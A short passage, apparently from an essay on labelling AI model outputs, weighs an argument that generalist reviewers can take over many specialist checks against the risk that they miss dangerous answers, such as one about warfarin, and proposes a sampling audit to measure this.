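Greenblatt also argued that much labelling doesn't need a specialist. A careful person can often tell whether an answer follows its instructions, contradicts itself or ignores part of the question, and vendors can hire many such people. If half of the checks now assigned to specialists need only good general judgement, giving those checks to other people would double the specialist time available for the rest, without raising specialists' pay or training more of them.

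But the laboratory has to sort the items correctly. A careful generalist would probably have approved the dangerous answer to the warfarin question without referring it to a physician. The laboratory could estimate how often this happens by having both generalists and specialists review a few hundred randomly chosen items, then counting the serious flaws that only the specialists found.
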